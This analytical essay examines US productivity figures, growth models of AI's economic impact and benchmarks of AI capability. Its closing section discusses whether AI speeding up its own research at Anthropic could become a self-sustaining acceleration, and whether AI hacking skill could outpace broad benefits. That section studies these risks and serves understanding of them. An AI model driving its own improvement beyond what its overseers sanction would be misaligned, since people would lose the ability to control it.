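Gordon therefore needs growth to fall back to about the 0.97% a year that he recorded for 2006–16, unless revisions lower the figures for past years. If growth slows only to his forecast of 1.20%, the decade will average about 1.9% and he will lose.

But the bet concerns only the rate of growth, so Brynjolfsson could win it even if AI had contributed very little. By the bureau's index, output per hour grew by roughly 2.0% a year from late 2019 to early 2024 and by 2.3% a year from then until mid-2026. More than half of the decade's growth so far had occurred by early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. AI may explain some of the later acceleration, but most of the improvement on the 2010s came before many firms could have reorganised around it.

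### Did output speed up, or did hours stop growing?

Labour productivity can rise because output grows faster or because employers get the same output from fewer hours. In July 2026 Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argued in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that hours explain the recent improvement. He puts productivity growth at about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 and 2.4% since 2022. Output grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, but annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the second.

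If labour earns 65% of income, and hours growth falls by 1.3 points while output and capital grow as before, measured TFP growth rises by about 0.8 points (0.65 × 1.3). The increase is the same whatever the reason for the missing hours. Firms might have had idle staff they could do without, or software might have taken over the work. Luck accepts this, but he adds that growth in capital also slowed, which is odd if firms were investing heavily in technology to replace workers. He allows that the statistics might be missing a great deal of intangible capital. That exception is important because Brynjolfsson's theory is about that kind of capital.

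Luck's own explanation is labour hoarding. Many firms kept more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and have since let the surplus shrink. A hotel that kept 50 people when it had work for 40 can later serve a quarter more guests without hiring anyone, which raises its output per hour by 25% without any new technology. It cannot repeat that gain once all 50 are fully occupied.

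Luck also compares the present with earlier episodes. During the internet boom of 1995–2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped because hours worked fell faster than output. He thinks the current figures look like those from 2009. He rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer because hours rose between 1987 and 1995 but are now falling.

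Hours have been nearly flat in the official series, rather than falling. In the bureau's index for nonfarm business, they rose by 0.7% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while output rose by 6%. That makes the 1990s a demanding standard, because employers in that decade could add workers as well as computers. With flat hours, output can grow by 5% only if productivity does too. Steady output growth with hardly any extra labour is less impressive than the internet boom, but it still needs an explanation.

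Luck cites a version of TFP that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts for utilisation. The adjustment removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, as when a factory runs its machines at full speed. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, this measure grew by 0.07%, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. Luck concludes that almost nothing remains of the boom after this adjustment.

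That overstates what the comparison can show. TFP also leaves out the contribution of extra capital per hour, so utilisation does not account for the whole gap between 2.5% and 0.07%. Some of the gap may come from new equipment, including computers that firms bought to run AI. Four quarters is also a short period for a measure as rough as TFP. Still, if AI was already making the economy much more efficient in 2025, we would expect TFP to have grown by more than 0.07%.

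The answer matters for public finances. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for Congress, began assuming that AI will raise productivity. Luck estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher if the part of the productivity pickup that came from slower growth in hours worked proved temporary.

### Are the gains where the AI is?

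If AI caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have risen more in industries that use more AI. Two studies tested this, and their results at first seem to conflict.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that productivity grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in industries where more firms used AI. It compares quarterly productivity data for each industry with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. On average, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster for every 10 percentage points of additional adoption. The relationship is loose, with adoption accounting for 19% of the variation between industries, and the paper notes that causality could run in either direction. A thriving industry may have more money to spend on AI.

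They then asked whether AI adoption explains which industries drove the national pickup. An industry's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy, and they compared each industry's contribution with its 2010–2019 level. Adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in these changes. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using AI less.

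Luck used six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. None of them predicted in which industries growth in hours worked had slowed after 2022, or in which productivity had accelerated by 2024. A measure of the surplus labour an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours. When he included both surplus labour and AI exposure in the same regression, surplus labour remained a strong predictor and AI exposure still had no predictive power.

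The studies mostly agree when they compare industries with their own past, where AI explains almost nothing. Çakır Melek and Miller found their positive link in how fast industries grew, and software and data processing were growing fast long before generative AI. The hoarding result is also less decisive than it looks, because hoarding explains hours, and an industry with surplus staff in 2021 could have adopted AI as well. Still, the studies together make it unlikely that AI had transformed whole industries by 2024.

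One result in the Kansas City study gives optimists some support. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth and found that the lowest contributors, making up about 64% of the economy, together added nothing. All of the net growth came from the remaining 36%, led by retail, information, professional services and real estate, and the gains were more concentrated than in the 2010s. New technologies often spread this way, through a few early adopters, and Çakır Melek and Miller note that the early phase of the computer era looked similar. But the same pattern would also appear if a few industries were doing well for unrelated reasons.

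### What the newer figures change

Both studies appeared before the November release. The Kansas City study's data end in mid-2025. Luck's industry data end in 2024, his accounting of hours and output ends in 2025, and the San Francisco series ends in early 2026. The reported November revision was to the second quarter of 2026, after all of these periods, so the new release does not change the studies' findings about the past.

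The continued growth in productivity counts somewhat against the hoarding explanation. Firms can release surplus staff only once, and Luck saw no reason to expect gains from that source to persist. Yet four years after the unwinding began, productivity was still growing by 2.1% a year, compared with 1.3% before the pandemic. The improvement in the second and third quarters of 2026 also came from stronger output, which Luck treats as the mark of a real technology boom. But the two preceding quarters were weak, so output grew by only a little over 2% over the year to the third quarter, well below the rates of the 1990s.

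Hours may also be flat because there are fewer people to hire. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the economy now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with growth in the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. Retirements and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration account for the change. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with firms still shedding unwanted workers or with AI replacing workers in large numbers. A shortage of workers would explain why hours stopped growing, but not why output kept growing. Better technology is one possible explanation, and it became somewhat more plausible during 2026. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 would test it much better than another national total, because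 they would show whether the gains have spread beyond the few industries where they began.

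## How far could AI raise economic growth?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual US growth range from 0.1 to nearly 30 percentage points. Forecasters at both ends agree that AI is improving quickly, but disagree about the balance between two effects. The first is that AI can speed up research, and the extra output can pay for more AI. The second is that output also depends on weak links, the tasks that AI does not speed up, which may limit total output however good AI becomes at everything else.

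### The feedback loop

Many economists trace long-run growth in income per person to new ideas, because everyone can use an idea at once. Every bakery can use a better recipe, for example, whereas an oven serves only one. These economists also think the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them. That number grows slowly, because it takes decades to raise and train a researcher. If an AI system can do research, a firm can add copies of it as fast as the firm can get computers to run them.

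Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a standard equation for how an economy produces ideas:

yearly addition to Q = q̄ × R^λ × Q^ϕ

- Q is the stock of ideas.
- R is the amount of resources that go into research.
- q̄ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the return to extra research. At 1, doubling research doubles the flow of new ideas. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
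- ϕ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If it is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier. If it is negative, people have already found the easy ideas.

Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and ϕ at −2, values they take from the study by Bloom and colleagues. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to R ÷ Q³. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate, so research must grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%. If all researchers are human, population growth eventually limits how fast research can grow.

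AI could remove this limit, because money can buy more of it. Research can then grow as fast as output, and what matters is how much comes back from each trip round the loop. An extra 1% of output buys 1% more research, which eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas. If those ideas raise output by less than 1%, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles down. If they raise it by more than 1%, each round is bigger, and growth speeds up without limit. In general:

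Φ = λ ÷ (1 − ϕ) × (percentage rise in output from 1% more ideas)

The rise in output includes the effect of the extra machines a richer economy can buy. When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit, even if the population is constant.

Here, "explodes" means that output would become infinite in a finite time. If Φ is 2, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that starts at 4.2% a year would need about twelve years for its first doubling, six for the next and three for the one after that, and output would become infinite after about 24 years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the sensible reading is that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such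 as energy or land, stopped it.

Aghion, Jones and Jones set out much of this in a 2019 chapter. By Jones and Tonetti's account, they found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but warned that bottlenecks might prevent it. Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and the research institute Epoch AI, which built a model called GATE, have also argued that explosive growth is possible. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate on the subject in Asterisk, Besiroglu says that the best growth models imply a very substantial acceleration, at least for a while, if AI becomes a suitable substitute for human labour. Most economists doubt that AI will automate production fully or substitute for human labour well enough to produce such growth.

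### How weak links limit output

A carmaker with unlimited wheels but only ten engines can build ten cars. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, s, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In the carmaker's case s is 0, because extra wheels cannot replace a missing engine. Most work is less rigid than that, but whenever s is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite.

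The size of the limit follows from the production function that Jones and Tonetti use. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, it is

output^(−a) = sum over all tasks of (amount of the task)^(−a), where a = (1 − s) ÷ s

If AI supplies an unlimited amount of some task, that task's term drops to zero. Under competition, a task's share of the sum equals its share of total costs. So if AI makes free a set of tasks that accounts for a share x of costs, a share 1 − x of the sum remains, and

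new output ÷ old output = (1 − x)^(−s ÷ (1 − s))

If x = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output doubles. The same arithmetic applies to a clerk who spends an hour reading each insurance claim and an hour phoning the customer. Software that reads claims instantly doubles the number the clerk can settle, and improving the software further cannot raise that number. If s = 0.2 and x is still 0.5, the exponent is −0.25 and output rises by only 19%.

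| Share of costs that becomes free | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The entries are multiples of current output. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer, which corresponds to s = 0.5. He and Tonetti prefer s = 0.3, which gives a gain of under 1%.

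Another figure in circulation, 19%, is attributed to Jones's article "A.I. and Our Economic Future". Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which it puts at 50% of economic inputs. By the formula, that requires s = 0.2, because s = 0.3 would give 35%. But s = 0.3 also gives 19% (printed as 18%) in Jones and Tonetti, who suppose that AI automates half of all labour, or about a third of GDP. The figure could therefore reflect either a lower elasticity or a smaller share of the economy, so it is ambiguous when quoted without the assumption behind it.

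The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, so it probably underestimates the gain. If AI replaced half of all labour, some of the displaced workers would move into tasks that AI cannot do, such as nursing and electrical work. This would ease the constraint that the formula holds fixed.

### How strong is the evidence for a low elasticity?

The gain depends heavily on s, the elasticity of substitution. If half of the economy becomes free, raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain from 19% to 100%, and at 1 the gain has no limit.

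Jones and Tonetti rely partly on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. One survey finds an average of 0.3, while two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because the estimates also include the effect of firms automating whole tasks, which makes such substitution look easier than it is.

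Their other evidence comes from computers. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but if s is below 1, they don't buy enough more to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending falls. A chip now has about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. That is strong evidence that computing was a poor substitute for the other things the economy needed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because those computers could not hold a conversation or write their own programs, so they still needed people to work with them.

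Radiology has so far fit Jones's view. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable.

### What happens when both effects operate

Eliminating half of all costs raises the *level* of output once, so it raises the growth rate only while the change is under way. A 19% gain spread over 35 years adds about half a percentage point a year, and the same gain over ten years adds about 1.8 points. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to keep removing weak links and also speed up research.

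Jones and Tonetti put the feedback loop and the weak links into one model and fitted it to American data. They first needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. No statistical agency counts this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them at various dates. They call this their "heroic measurement". On these numbers, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Had firms stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of subsequent TFP growth would have been lost. (Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with them, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.)

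The advantage of machines depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. When Jones and Tonetti halved that pace, the minimum advantage fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The broad story that automation drove growth may well hold up with better measurement, but the forecasts below are subject to the same uncertainty.

They simulated two futures, one in which automation continues as it has since 1950 and one in which every machine in the economy improves as fast as the computer industry has:

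| | Historical pattern | Everything like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

In the historical case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. These numbers are preliminary. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the 2060 figure at 19%. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%.

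In the historical case, φ is close to 1, and with population growing at 1% a year the formula for steady growth gives 0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05 = 19% a year. So even the cautious version of the model eventually reaches a growth rate that no rich country has ever had, though it takes far longer than a century.

Growth after that depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people are likely to keep doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. If machines eventually do all such work, growth explodes in both cases. If people must always do 3% of it, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the historical case, growth looks the same either way for the next 75 years.

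The fast case starts too high, with growth already at 4.2% a year in 2020 and passing 6% by 2030, whereas Jones himself puts long-run American growth at about 2% a year. The case is better read without its dates, as an illustration of how quickly growth could build up once machines everywhere improved like computers.

### What the model may leave out

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that hardly anything in this model is specific to AI. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. Coey suggests several changes, most of which would make the model's growth faster.

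One criticism concerns incentives. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but inventors should concentrate on weak links because improving those is most profitable. This criticism is fair but only partial, since inventors have had the same incentive since 1950 and the measured pace of automation already reflects their efforts.

I think many economists would concede that a better objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI. In the model, research leads to more research by raising output, because a richer economy spends more on research of every kind. An AI company whose systems design better systems doesn't have to wait for the economy to get richer.

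Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, which would ease the limit that slow growth in human labour places on growth in the model. Finally, λ and ϕ may change, because AI might direct research better or help scientists combine earlier findings. The existing estimates come from a period when only people did this work. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* includes a similar argument about teamwork. Large projects are hard to divide among people, who communicate slowly, and artificial minds that grow larger could ease that bottleneck much faster than writing or the internet did.

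Weak links also limit research itself. If AI did for free the tasks that make up half of all research costs, then with s = 0.3, effective research would rise by 35%. With ϕ = −2, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger (the cube root of 1.35), before any feedback, which is a useful gain but far from explosive. The optimists' case requires AI to take over nearly all of research, including the experiments.

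Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The two disagree more about timing than about economics, since someone who expects machines to do nearly everything by the late 2030s can accept the weak-links formula and still predict explosive growth.

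### The forecasts side by side

Official forecasters expect AI to add very little to growth. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the American economy will grow by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. That includes 0.1 percentage points a year from AI's effect on productivity, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. This makes output about 1% higher by 2036, as Fortune (2026) reports, but slow growth in the labour force roughly offsets the gain.

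| Forecast | Effect of AI, or growth with AI | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | under 0.1 points a year on TFP | the next ten years only |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | 0.1 points a year | gradual adoption by businesses |
| Cowen, 2026 | 0.5 points a year | slow adoption in about half of the economy |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 points a year on TFP | Acemoglu's question with different empirical choices |
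| Jones and Tonetti, historical case | 2.5% growth by 2075 | automation at its pace since 1950 |
| Jones, fast case | 13% growth by 2040 | all machines improving like computers |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% growth by 2040 | automation earlier than in Jones's fast case |

Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* claims that experts agree AI will modestly strengthen growth, but only the upper rows of the table show a modest effect. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in under six years, and one growing at 30% doubles in under three.

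Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel differ by at least a factor of seven, even though both are for the same quantity over the same decade. The small forecasts are therefore less reliable than their agreement might suggest. They also cover too short a period for AI-driven research to affect output much, so an economist could accept all of them and still expect rapid growth in the 2040s.

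### Cowen's half a point

Cowen's estimate of AI's effect on annual economic growth has barely changed, though AI has improved a great deal. It was a quarter to half a percentage point in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (August 2023). Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, put it at half a point and called it "very much a guess". He forecast a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5% in a talk on 21 May 2026, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

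In Sana's interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he explains that he hasn't changed his estimate because the bottleneck is how people adopt and use AI, not its quality. He bases the size of the effect on the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He agrees that AI is far better than that software, but the same humans have to put it to use. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients will still have to wait for regulators to approve them.

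The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Cowen on this in 2024. Cowen had appealed to cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of spending. A barber cuts hair no faster than a century ago but has to earn a wage that competes with other jobs, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Patel replied that this happens because workers are scarce, and that with AI a barbershop could have a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that whenever one input becomes plentiful, the others become the constraint. He said that clean water is still unreliable in much of sub-Saharan Africa, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

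This is the weak-links argument in ordinary language, and Cowen's answer is right under his explicit assumption that there are no universal humanoid robots. Whether it meets Patel's objection depends on that assumption, because people remain the constraint if AI can only advise the barber, but not if it can also cut hair.

Cowen rejects Jones's models, however, because he thinks they depend too much on a single factor, population. He told Patel he was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. His evidence is that Korea, China and India brought an enormous number of educated people into the world economy without speeding up American growth. But the same thing would have happened if ideas were getting harder to find and the newcomers had prevented a slowdown, so the evidence doesn't favour Cowen's view over Jones's.

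Half a percentage point of extra growth a year does not add up to much. After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5% is about 16% richer than one growing at 2%, and after forty it is 22% richer. Compounding alone cannot produce the change Cowen describes. He told Patel that the same half a point would transform the entire world over thirty or forty years, and told Sana that people would look back on "two completely different worlds".

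Cowen argues that growth statistics measure radical technology badly. A cure for pancreatic cancer would lower the price of surviving it from infinity to a finite sum, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a growth rate. If someone uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours and takes the rest of the time off, the time saved doesn't raise GDP. He compares the coming decades to 1895–1925, when each year felt fairly normal but the world changed radically over the whole period.

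This defence is reasonable, and Gordon's figures for electricity and the car support it. But it makes the half-point a forecast only of measured GDP growth, so a low number isn't evidence that the change will be mild. Nor is it evidence that the change will be safe, since Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. The defence also leaves Cowen's larger claim untestable unless he says which changes outside GDP he expects and by when. He does this roughly for health, where he thinks medicine will cure almost everything that kills people over about forty years.

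### What would tell the two camps apart

A few more years of GDP figures would test the forecasts of the fastest growth. If American growth is still between 2% and 3% in the early 2030s, a 30% growth rate by 2040 will look very unlikely, although a sudden late acceleration would remain possible. The same figures would do little to settle the dispute between Cowen, the Congressional Budget Office and the historical case, because they differ by only tenths of a point, which is less than the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

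The pace of automation would be more informative. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that links it to Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × share of remaining human tasks automated each year) ÷ 3%

Φ passes 1 when that share reaches about 1.75% a year. The estimate for the past is 1.7%, which would put the economy almost exactly at the threshold already, though the method behind the estimate can't show whether it is above or below. An explosion would be extremely slow just above the threshold. At 4%, the computer industry's rate, machines would take over half of the tasks that people now do in about 17 years, compared with about 41 years at 1.7%. A regular survey of who or what performs a fixed list of tasks could distinguish those two rates within several years, and would be a much better method than asking a chatbot.

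The share of national income that goes to AI and the computers that run it should indicate the elasticity. If AI keeps getting cheaper and its share keeps rising for a decade or more, then AI is either a good substitute for other inputs or is taking over the weak links, and both would favour the optimists. A rise over two or three years would be weak evidence, because the share of income going to computers also rose during the internet boom and then fell.

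The best measure of AI's effect on research is the share of the whole process it can do, from choosing a question to running the experiment. AI could write all the code and propose all the hypotheses without changing much if the experiments still take years. Cowen expects that testing AI's new ideas will require millions of people, and he doubts that simulation can replace experiments in most sciences within twenty or thirty years. He has guessed that a drug that once took twenty years to develop might take ten. If safe new drugs began to arrive in two, that would be strong evidence against his account of human bottlenecks.

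He told Sana that he would immediately update his growth estimates if he saw governments, universities and hospitals working as hard as they could to build AI into what they do.

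## Can the technology and its dangers outrun the economy?

Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth a year would look ordinary in the data. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, thinks the internet changed the world profoundly between 1990 and 2020 without moving growth off his 2% trend line, and that AI will probably change it even more between 2015 and 2045. If a technology can transform daily life without altering the growth rate, it might also become much more dangerous without altering it. We need measures of AI itself to find out whether this is happening.

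### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually works much faster.

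METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons are doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

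These figures depend a good deal on METR's choices. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper, although the models were the same. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has almost as much trouble with a task that takes people 2 minutes as with one that takes them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The early part of METR's trend overstates the models' progress, and the part above 30 minutes is more reliable.

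Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. A point has no natural meaning, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give some idea of its size in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points. The index is limited by the quality of its benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions with known answers.

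Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation at the company, found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall conclusion. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos.

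The most striking series is also the least reliable. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rise is probably real, but nobody outside the company knows how a 26% share affects the speed of research.

### More code than finished software

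So far the economy has gained much less than these series might suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Weak links would produce this pattern, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

Company executives report even smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Economic statistics do miss some of the benefit, because users value chatbots at considerably more than the companies that provide them earn.

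Another possibility is that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Its human testers also come to each task without background, like new hires, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this criticism much further, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is good evidence against treating the horizon as a measure of how much real work AI can do, but weaker evidence against METR's finding of an acceleration. That finding concerns Anthropic, and Naam uses hardly any data from the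 company, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

METR has since tried to test the kind of work its older tasks left out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the new results, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

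Developers can train a model intensively on any task where a computer can check the answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code. It is much harder to train a model to choose a promising research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while output does not.

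Breaking into a computer system resembles the narrow kind of task, because the attacker quickly learns whether an attempt worked. AI's skill at hacking could therefore improve as fast as its skill at coding, while most work in the economy still requires better judgement than AI has.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between capability and output could widen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this becomes a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding researchers and computing power. Their condition is

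(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (effect of better algorithms on the index) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They set the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and index scores. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

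They estimate the actual rise from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the return has probably been increasing, so its recent value may be higher than the average over the whole period.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. With a return of 9%, the product is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. An initial 1% gain in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.59%, which leads to 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI would then more than double what human researchers achieve, though progress would fade if the companies stopped adding people and chips.

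The paper was out by July 2026 and revised in September, before METR published its investigation of Anthropic. METR attributed most of the acceleration there to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. At a return of 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). So if the internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the employees' reports, taken literally, would put the loop above the threshold.

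That condition is doubtful, and so are the reported gains if taken literally. They come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Research needs experiments as well as staff, so a twelvefold gain in each person's own work means a smaller gain in research as a whole. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call their calibration "very loose", but also say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

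Outsiders have little chance of settling this question at present. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

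In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. American labour productivity grew by 2.1% over roughly the same year in which Anthropic's pace of improvement nearly doubled.

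### Why harm may need fewer steps than benefit

Economists often trace the idea of weak links to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal became brittle in the cold. The seal's failure was enough to destroy the shuttle even if every other part worked perfectly. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of development, named after the seal.

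Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because output rises a lot only when nearly every link improves. They may also speed up the harm, because someone who wants to do damage can do it by breaking a single link.

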